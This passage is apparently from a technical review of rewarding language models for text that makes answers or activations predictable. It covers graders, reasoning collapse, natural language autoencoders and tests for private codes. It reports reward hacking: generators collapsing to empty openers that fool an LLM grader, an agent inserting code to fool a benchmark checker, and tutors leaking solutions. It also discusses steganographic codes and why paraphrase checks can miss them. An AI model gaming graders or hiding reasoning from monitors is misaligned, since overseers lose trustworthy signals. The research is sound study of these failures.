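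Cetin and colleagues also tested whether the reward identifies good explanations. They sampled 16 explanations per problem from the teacher before reward training, sorted them by reward into 16 datasets, and trained a student on each. Higher-ranked datasets generally produced better students, with a correlation above 0.89. This supports using the reward to choose among ordinary explanations. It is weaker evidence about explanations from a teacher trained to maximise the reward, because that teacher may find high-scoring texts that were absent from the original samples. Cetin and colleagues suggest training the teacher and student together as future work, but this could allow the two models to develop a private code.

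### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (*The Assistance Dilemma*, 2026) took another approach to the copying problem. They trained tutors to help a fixed student model with mathematics problems in a dialogue of up to 22 turns. The student then attempted a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. Its context still included its own turns from the dialogue, but not the tutor's.

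The reward is based on the improvement in the student's success rate on the new problem. If the rate was $p_0$ before the dialogue and is $p_1$ after it, a positive gain counts as

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A rise from 40% to 55%, for example, counts as 0.25. The tutor also has to pass two checks by another language model, one for factual errors and one for giving away the solution. If it fails either check, a fixed penalty replaces the gain.

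Hiding the tutor's words did not stop the tutor from giving solutions away. A 4-billion-parameter tutor gave them away in 61% of 494 test dialogues when trained without the two checks, and in 31% when trained with them. The average gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. Macina and colleagues explain that the student improved about as much when it copied a solution into its own turns as when it worked one out. Giving solutions away therefore neither helped nor hurt the tutor in training, so training did not discourage it.

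The comparison used one training run per version, and Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor may overfit to the one student it trains with. Their largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, still performed well in simulated lessons with a different student model. When all five tutors in that comparison were given the same simple instructions, it scored highest for guiding the student through the problem.

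### A grader that accepted empty openings

A grader model checks these tutors. It takes the generator's response, the correct answer and usually the question, and labels the response right or wrong. Unlike a predictor, it does not produce its own answer. Developers use graders when a simple comparison with the correct answer would fail, for example because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

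A generator can exploit either a fixed predictor or a fixed grader, but improving these models has opposite effects. If a perfect predictor is given the question, it answers correctly whatever text the generator produces, so filler gets full reward, whereas a perfect grader would reject filler.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses imperfect graders that give a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest. The generator is therefore trained to maximise the probability of acceptance, whether or not the response is correct. Suppose a generator answers 40% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts a certain stock phrase 90% of the time. The generator can use the phrase for every question and get more than twice the reward it would get by trying to answer.

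*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a training run in which this happened. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 30,000 questions, and the grader was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.3% of the responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest contained only a promise to solve the problem step by step. The grader accepted about 90% of these responses.

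The training included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01. At that weight, a reward increase of 0.14 offsets a millionfold difference in probability under the starting model. The openers were probably far less unusual than that, since language models often begin their answers with such phrases, and the generator only had to learn to stop after the first line.

Zhao and colleagues tested this grader on ten responses without content, including punctuation marks and similar openers. On grade-school mathematics questions, it accepted them 87.6% of the time on average, although it was instructed to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. Removing the question from its input reduced the rate to zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large graders may solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the response. This can't be the whole explanation,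 because removing the question reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. For open-ended questions, a grader may also need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Across five sets of questions, the 72-billion-parameter grader accepted 66.8% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Having the larger grader reason before its verdict, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, reduced the rate on some sets but raised it to 95.5% on grade-school mathematics.

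### Repairing the grader

To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues added examples of empty responses to a grader's training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses labelled as right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had another language model write a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, which typically restated the task. They labelled these first sentences as wrong and trained new graders on the combined data.

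The repaired 7-billion-parameter grader accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response and question set. None of the ten test responses were among the added examples, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

However, much of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. A version trained only on the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The added openings helped most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

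The repair did not make the grader much stricter with genuine answers. On 500 responses, its agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the version without the added openings. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree.

Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating the collapsed training run with the repaired grader. They tested it on a fixed list of responses, but a generator in training can keep trying new responses until it finds one the grader still accepts. The added examples cover only openings, and Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might cause similar errors.

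*Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents whose developers used its automatic checker as a training reward. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the language model inside the checker to accept wrong results. The developers then added a check on the style of the output, which stopped the exploit in later training runs.

A more accurate grader also reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two graders, one of which agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgments and the other on 92%. With the weaker grader, the generator's performance peaked partway through training, but with the stronger one it was still improving at the end. The panel still rejected some of the improvements that the stronger grader had credited.

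Imperfect graders don't always lead to collapse. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares twelve graders and concludes that training is robust to their errors, but it does not test specifically for exploitation. The clearest failure tied to a particular grader involved a small, 1.7-billion-parameter generator. On one benchmark, responses grew towards the 5,000-token limit with every grader, and by the end of training the limit cut off 35% to 96% of them. The generators had no effective KL penalty, and the results do not show whether the longer responses were more useful or only scored better.

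## Language models trained to write text from which a target can be predicted

A language model that reasons before answering both generates the intermediate text and predicts the answer from it, so its reward comes from its own probabilities rather than those of a separate student model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups rewarded such models for text that made a known target easier to predict. In some runs the text shrank to almost nothing, while in others it stayed long and mostly readable. The outcome depended largely on whether the model needed the text to predict the target.

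### Rewards based on a known answer

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes an answer and gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. That works for numbers but not for proofs, because a correct proof can take many forms. Likelihood-based rewards avoid this comparison. The trainer places the reference answer after the model's reasoning and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several versions of this reward, including these four for a reference answer of $n$ tokens.

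| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $q_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$ |
| Average probability (similar to RLPR) | $\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_\theta(a^\star_t\mid x,z,a^\star_{<t})$ |
| Log-probability | $\log q_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$ |
| JEPO | $\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} q_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z_i)$ |

The VeriFree reward is the probability that the model would write the reference answer word for word. On average it equals the 0-or-1 reward, but it is less noisy because the trainer doesn't need to sample an answer. It fails for long answers. Before training, one of the models in these experiments assigned mathematical proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. At that rate, a 500-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-280}$.

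RLPR averages the token probabilities, so one improbable token lowers its reward much less than it lowers VeriFree's. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the average is 0.60, whereas the VeriFree reward is 0.008.

JEPO scores a group of $G$ texts together (four in these experiments). The model's probability of giving the answer is an average over all the texts it might write, and the logarithm of this average is higher than the average of the logarithms. If one text gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average log-probability is −1.20, but the logarithm of the average probability is −0.69. A failed attempt therefore lowers the score less when another attempt succeeds.

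### Reasoning that vanished on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers. The other two, which have mostly long answers, are a set of about 50,000 proofs and Alpaca, a similarly sized set of general instructions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to give the answer straight after the question, without reasoning.

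The table shows results for Llama. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token of the reference answer, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens. The lengths include formatting tokens, and a length of 5 tokens means no reasoning.

| Dataset | Training | Reasoning length (tokens) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 327 | 67.29 |
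| MATH | Log-probability | 299 | 2.21 |
| MATH | VeriFree | 314 | 7.14 |
| MATH | Fine-tuning without reasoning | 5 | 2.63 |
| Proofs | None | 474 | 3.62 |
| Proofs | Log-probability | 9 | 3.04 |
| Proofs | Average probability | 9 | 3.05 |
| Proofs | JEPO | 34 | 3.04 |
| Proofs | VeriFree | 470 | 3.62 |
| Proofs | Fine-tuning without reasoning | 5 | 3.04 |

On proofs, log-probability training cut the reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9, and the perplexity only matched that of the model trained without reasoning. The remaining tokens seem to have had no influence on the prediction. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the answer's probability over 32 sampled texts, the log-probability was the same as with a single text (−1.1124 per token), so it didn't matter which text the model wrote. On MATH, by contrast, the same averaging raised the log-probability from −0.79 to −0.68.

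Qwen's reasoning on proofs also shrank from 226 tokens to 5. On Alpaca, Llama's reasoning shrank from 134 tokens to 14 and Qwen's from 84 to 17.

The average-probability reward had the same effect, so the logarithm alone wasn't responsible. With VeriFree, the reasoning on proofs kept its length only because the model learned nothing, and the model's perplexity stayed at 3.62.

On mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability training also shortened the reasoning at first, but the length then recovered. Qwen's reasoning on DeepScaleR grew from 218 tokens before training to 533 after, and its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 37.9%. Training with the 0-or-1 reward reached 38.3%. The reasoning helped, since fine-tuning without it reached only 11.5%.

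These accuracies were measured with Qwen choosing the most probable token at each step. When Qwen sampled its answers instead, log-probability training reached 25.8%, compared with 38.6% for the 0-or-1 reward. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

### Why the reasoning shrank and did not recover

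The initial drop in reasoning length probably happened because training favoured shorter texts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 reasoning texts for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama. Among texts for the same proof problem, longer ones tended to give the reference proof a lower log-probability. This correlation disappeared when they pooled the texts for all problems, but the trainer compares only texts for the same problem. With the probability reward on MATH, the correlation within each problem was slightly positive, and the reasoning did not shrink.

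The untrained model also assigned the correct answer a higher probability straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Its reasoning therefore lowered the score, and the easiest way to raise the score was to remove the reasoning.

The model could meanwhile improve as a predictor, because part of the gradient trains it directly on the correct answer. Once the reasoning has disappeared, this training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, which explains why the two perplexities match.

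It is less clear why the reasoning never recovered on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. The first is that the model needs longer training to learn which tokens helped in a long text. They point out that this doesn't explain why VeriFree caused no drop on short mathematics answers, and that if it were right, a penalty for short reasoning should have helped. The second, which they did not test, is that a long answer gives the model time to reason internally while it processes the answer, so it has less need for written reasoning.

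The scoring method may also contribute. The model predicts each token of the reference proof after reading all the earlier ones, which already contain correct reasoning. A good plan might help it predict the first few steps, but by the middle of the proof the reference text has revealed most of the plan.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three repairs. The first was a stronger KL penalty. The second was a penalty for short reasoning,

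$$R_{\text{length}}(z)=r\,\min\{|z|-\ell_0,\,0\},$$

which subtracts $r$ for every token below a threshold $\ell_0$ of between 100 and 500 tokens. They chose $r$ to cancel roughly what the model had gained by shortening its reasoning in the first 40 steps. Both repairs kept the reasoning longer, but they lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

The third repair was a warm start to get the predictor used to text that contains reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated reasoning with the original model, then fine-tuned the model to predict the correct answer after that reasoning, without training it on the reasoning text. After log-probability training, the model wrote 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning instead of almost none, but its perplexity was no better than after fine-tuning without reasoning.

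The collapse may not be permanent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues, who introduced JEPO in 2025, eventually got better results on long answers than fine-tuning without reasoning did. They used about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning might therefore become useful on long answers too, but only with much more training than short ones need.

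### Hiding the question from the predictor

Empty text scores badly if the predictor can't see the question. Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to write 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, depending on the dataset, and then predict the answer from this text alone. They call the method Markovian, after processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. The reward is

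$$R=\ln q_\theta(a^\star\mid z)-\ln q_0(a^\star\mid z_0),$$

where $q_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $z_0$ is the reasoning that this copy writes for the same question. The second term doesn't depend on $z$, so it only sets a baseline for each question.

The table compares this with the same training when the question stays visible. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, and the addition task is to sum fifteen numbers between 1 and 99.

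| Dataset | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with most of the drop on MMLU. MMLU's exam questions and answer choices may be hard to condense into 150 tokens.

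Part of the gain probably comes from finishing within the length limit. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. The untrained model restated the problem and set up an equation, but reached the limit before solving it. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted the result from 120 and got 108 pounds.

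Training the predictor directly mattered less here than on proofs. When Viteri and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, average accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 66.6% for the full method and 19.2% before training. On GSM8K, accuracy without it was 62.2%, higher than with the full method. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to write better text, although the writer and predictor share weights and so never change independently.

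The method did not always work. Training collapsed to 0% accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP when the baseline came from the average of past rewards instead of from other texts for the same question. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the addition task.

### Damaging the text

Viteri and colleagues then tested how much each model relied on its text. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end of the text, and measured how far accuracy fell. Averaged over all kinds of damage, accuracy fell more for the model that couldn't see the question than for the matched model, by 25.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

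The design of the comparison partly explains the larger loss, because the matched model can still use the question when its text is damaged. The result confirms that the predictor uses the text, but doesn't show that it uses the text's ordinary meaning, since deleting tokens would also damage a private code.

On ARC-Challenge, cutting off the beginning of the text caused an extra loss of 43.9 points, compared with 6.9 for cutting off the end, so the useful part was mostly near the beginning. The model may name its choice first and then elaborate, in which case the rest of the text would help the predictor little.

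The exception was addition, where the matched model was slightly more sensitive to damage even though it could see all fifteen numbers. With a fifth of the characters damaged, both models lost about half of their correct answers. Neither can add fifteen numbers without writing down the running total, so the task itself requires the text. This may also be why reasoning persisted on short mathematics answers in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, although their predictor always saw the question.

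### Whether the reasoning is a private code

Viteri and colleagues argue that the KL penalty and the tendencies a model learns in pretraining discourage private codes. Their experiments don't isolate either influence. Every variant they compare changes some other part of the method, so none shows what happens without the KL penalty.

The strength of that penalty relative to the reward also varies during training. Its weight is 0.1, but the trainer divides the rewards by their spread among the texts for the same question. If the spread is 0.1 nats, a text that scores 0.1 nats above average gains one unit of reward, which at this weight offsets roughly a 22,000-fold difference in probability under the original model. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest when all the texts score about the same, and that is when a small signal hidden in the wording could make a difference.

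Another argument is that a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't finish a long calculation while reading the question and has to use the text it writes as working space. This argument is convincing for the addition task but weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the model may be able to predict the answer before it writes anything.

The best evidence against a code is that, as Llama trained on GSM8K, its texts also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, none of which had trained with it. Viteri and colleagues consider GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, incapable of decoding a sophisticated hidden message. When Mistral trained on predicting how Wikipedia articles continue, its texts likewise became more useful to Llama.

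These results make it unlikely that a private code produced most of the improvement. The text could still contain a weak code, because other models would benefit from the readable part anyway. They could also benefit by copying the answer. In a printed example from the addition task, the trained model writes every running total correctly and then states "The answer is 761". Any model that can copy a number could use this text, even if it couldn't follow the steps. The steps here are correct and a person can check them, but the reward alone doesn't require the model to show them. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

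Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that language models learn to hide a message in text far more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form (*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*).

### Describing a model's activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of training to a different target, a language model's activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model uses to represent a token as it reads. The researchers wanted to translate activations into English so that people could inspect what a model represents but does not output. Anthropic has used the method to examine new Claude models before release.

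The generator, called the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of that activation. The predictor, called the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's earlier layers. It receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h(z)$ is the estimate from description $z$, the basic reward is $-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$.

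The target is a vector and not an answer, but the incentive is the same. Up to a constant,

$$-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2 = 2\sigma^2\log \mathcal N\big(h;\,\hat h(z),\,\sigma^2 I\big),$$

where the right-hand side contains the log-probability of $h$ under a normal distribution centred on the reconstruction. The verbaliser therefore earns more when its text makes the target more predictable, whatever the text means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say openly that nothing in this objective requires a description to be readable or related to the activation's content.

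The design has several features that encourage shortcuts. The two models train together, so they can develop a private code. The verbaliser also receives the target activation, like a generator that is given the correct answer. It can't write out the whole vector in a few hundred tokens, but it could learn to reproduce the text that the original model was reading. The reconstructor has the same early layers as that model, so it could then recompute the activation from the copied text.

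### A readable starting point

Training from unmodified copies was unstable. The verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word, and its first descriptions made no sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. This is strong evidence of a private code, since the reconstructor was evidently getting information from text that people couldn't read.

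Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During joint training, a KL penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from ordinary text.

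The measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The warm start alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions stayed in readable English and kept the style of Claude's summaries.

The reconstructor adapted to readable text first in these runs, so the contrast with the garbled runs fits the earlier account of lock-in. Training used both a warm start and a KL penalty, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce a code anyway, although they haven't observed this.

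### Checks for hidden information

To check for hidden information, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or changed the order of their points. Reconstructions from the rewritten descriptions were only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording, spelling or order.

Two other rewrites did considerably more damage. One removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The damage may also have grown later in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code because both rewrites remove information. But the result shows that the reconstructor used some content that a careful editor would remove.

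False statements can help the reconstructor in the same way. In one example, the description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly said that the text mentioned a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. The error still points to the right country and subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, and removing false but related ones damaged it more than removing unrelated ones, although both patterns were noisy.

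A code could therefore develop in the choice of claims. For example, naming one king rather than another could come to signal something about the activation. Paraphrase and translation would leave such a code intact because they preserve the claims, so tests that only change the wording could not detect it. No experiment shows that such a code has developed.

The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. Part of the decline may come from the reward, which used a logarithmic version of the reconstruction error. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was much better at the same reconstruction error.

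Other experiments suggest that the reconstructor does use the ordinary meanings of words. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of an activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in this description to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

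The descriptions also depend on more than the input text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and applied existing verbalisers that had not been trained on these altered models. For identical prompts containing none of the secret words, the descriptions named that model's secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbaliser that only guessed the input text would have produced the same words for every model.

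### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Readable descriptions can still be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and describing its role in the model. They argue that successful reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the activation.

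Their example is a description of an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the words alone, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the target, even if the claim is false.

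Šekrst and Geld argue that if reconstruction measured truth, a false claim should be equally unhelpful whether or not it was close to the subject. The order observed in the deletion experiment instead depends on how close a claim is to the content of the text, and true claims are the closest on average. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment also doesn't show whether statements about the model's reasoning are accurate.

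The rabbit experiment is the obvious counterexample, since changing a claim about the model's plan changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can affect the reconstruction, but argue that the evidence for the interpretation was the change in the model's output, which the reward never measures. The same edit might have worked if the activation represented a general association with rabbits rather than a plan.

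The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often descriptions are wrong in this way. An accurate account of an activation's role may often be an efficient way to identify the activation, in which case training would favour accurate accounts. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of information.

### When better reconstruction stopped helping

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some of that evidence. They trained verbalisers for Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions revealed specific facts. These included details about a text's author, such as age or native language, whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and which technique the model had used to solve a mathematics problem.

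The descriptions contained information that an ordinary reader could use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about the age or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written, and worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. If the descriptions had been a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor, they would not have helped Qwen3-8B answer.

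All the test scores rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the verbalisers kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but their scores for hints and authors' ages stopped improving. Their scores for mathematical techniques and historical periods fell, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

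Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some facts were useful to a person but contributed little to the reconstruction, so the verbaliser replaced them with details that contributed more. For hints and authors' ages, they think the activations may contain little more information. The decline supports Šekrst and Geld's point that a better reconstruction is not necessarily a better explanation, but it shows that reconstructions and explanations improve together for a while.

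A description can improve reconstruction without explaining anything by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted the original text, but noted that the limit of under 500 tokens prevents them from copying longer texts in full. A much shorter quotation can still be enough for substantial reconstruction. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text explained 0.64 of the variance.

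Another verbaliser received the activations for 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions explained about 0.8 of the variance, but they quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, so much of its reconstruction could have come from the quotation. It still scored about as well as the standard version or better on the other tests, apart from a slow start on secret words, so copying had not yet displaced the useful content.

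Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, which another language model judged. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims but became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at a university, the standard verbaliser's description named the wrong universities, while the description from the verbaliser trained for accuracy referred only to an "academic event" that was "likely" at a university.

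Using the accuracy reward for only 50 extra steps at the end worked better. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the descriptions revealed inserted concepts less often.

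## Tests that tell meaningful text from shortcuts

A high answer score alone can't show that a text is meaningful, because the text may be a private code, or the predictor may be ignoring it. To find out what the text contributes, researchers have to change the text or the predictor and measure whether the text still improves the score.

### Six tests

The simplest test is to blank out the text. If the score stays the same, the predictor did not need the text, as with Latcinnik and Berant's first large predictor. A drop shows only that the predictor used the text in some way. The drop can also overstate the benefit, because a predictor that was always given text in training may handle an empty input badly. A separate predictor trained without text gives a fairer comparison.

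Researchers can also swap texts between questions. Fixed filler still helps the predictor after a swap because the text hardly changes, while codes, copied answers and useful explanations stop helping because they relate to the wrong question.

Paraphrasing the text changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it should break a code based on punctuation or word choice while preserving most of the benefit of a useful explanation. A copied answer also stays useful to the predictor, because any faithful paraphrase still names the answer.

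A predictor that took no part in training has had no chance to learn a code. It can still use a copied answer, and if it shares the original predictor's quirks, filler may also help it.

Researchers can test for copying by giving a predictor the text without the question. If it can predict the answer, the text reveals that answer, although good explanations often do too.

People can judge whether a text gives reasons, but they can't see a code hidden in ordinary prose or tell whether the predictor used the reasons. They may also favour explanations that give the answer away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, and their ratings were best predicted by whether a model could work out the answer from the explanation alone.

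The table shows what each test should find. "Loss" means that the text's benefit disappears or shrinks a lot.

| Text | Blank out | Swap | Paraphrase | Fresh predictor | Answer from text alone | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored text | No loss | No loss | No loss | Usually no benefit | Usually not readable | Can be anything |
| Private code | Loss | Loss | Loss, if the paraphrase breaks the code | No benefit | Readable only by the trained predictor | Poor, unless ordinary prose hides the code |
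| Fixed filler | Loss | No loss | Possible loss | Benefit only with shared quirks | Not readable | Poor |
| Answer copying | Loss | Loss | No loss | Benefit | Readable | Should be poor, but often isn't |
| Useful text | Loss | Loss | Little loss | Benefit | Often readable | Good |

Text collapse is not in the table because its length gives it away.

### A worked example

Suppose a predictor answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without any text, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. One generator writes filler that raises accuracy to 70%. A second uses a private code and a third writes useful explanations, and both of these raise accuracy to 90%. A fresh predictor also scores 60% without text. The results might look like this:

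| Text | Original text | Swapped text | Paraphrased text | Fresh predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | 70% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Private code | 90% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Useful explanation | 90% | 58% | 88% | 85% |

Swapping texts between questions identifies the filler, since the same phrase works equally well with any question, but it does not separate the code from the explanation. After the swap, the code signals the right answer only half the time, so a predictor that follows it falls to 50% accuracy. An explanation of another question gives the predictor nothing relevant and may mislead it slightly. Paraphrasing the text or giving it to a fresh predictor does separate the two, because either change preserves the meaning of the text but not the convention behind the code.

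A copied answer would produce roughly the same row as the useful explanation, so telling them apart requires checking what the text contains besides the answer.

### Where paraphrases and fresh predictors fall short

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) examines a version of the paraphrasing test in which researchers train a new model on paraphrased reasoning and check whether it performs as well. The result is hard to interpret because nobody can be sure that the paraphraser has preserved all of the meaning or destroyed all of the hidden code. Performance may fall because the paraphraser lost ordinary content, or hold because it kept the code. The paper therefore argues that this is a poor way to detect codes, although it adds that codes which arise by themselves in training may be noisier and easier to destroy.

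*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) cites a developer's report of such an experiment, in which a base model learned about as well from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. The result is mildly reassuring, but the same doubt applies. The paper also points out that the choice of paraphraser matters, because a weak model may miss important content, while a copy of the model under test might cooperate with it and preserve the code. If the reasoning is paraphrased only occasionally, a model could reason in code for a while and then state the result in plain words, which a later paraphrase would leave intact.

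Transfer to a fresh predictor is easier to measure, but it can succeed just because the text states the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), one model wrote out its reasoning and another received longer and longer portions of it. When the second model had to answer immediately, its success on AIME competition problems came largely from portions that already stated the answer, but partial texts helped on all the benchmarks when it could continue reasoning first. Cutting the text off before the answer appears is therefore a useful addition to the test.

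*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) compares models that receive no reasoning, their own reasoning, or another model's. It measures whether the models reach the same conclusion, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can score well. Combining sentences from several models made the conclusions more consistent, which suggests that some of each model's reasoning is specific to that model.

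*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) estimates how much of the benefit from a model's reasoning is specific to that model. A judge model reads one model's reasoning and predicts either that model's answers or another model's. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 for other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore information about the task. The rest was specific to Llama, but it could be Llama's particular mistakes, stated openly, rather than a code.

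### Adjusting for leaked answers

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. An explanation that states the output makes prediction trivial, so *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* proposes a score, LAS, that treats explanations that reveal the output separately from those that don't. The observer, called the simulator, is a T5 language model trained to predict the explained model's outputs. The researchers sometimes removed the question or the explanation during training so that the simulator learned to work with either one alone.

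Let $\hat y_i$ be the model's output for question $x_i$ and $z_i$ its explanation. An explanation is leaking, written $k_i=1$, if the simulator can predict $\hat y_i$ from $z_i$ alone, and non-leaking, $k_i=0$, otherwise. For each group, with $n_k$ examples, the gain is

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,z_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1).$$

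Each $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 95%, a gain of 25 points. With the other 20, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. The overall gain is 19 points, but LAS is only (25 − 5)/2 = 10 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

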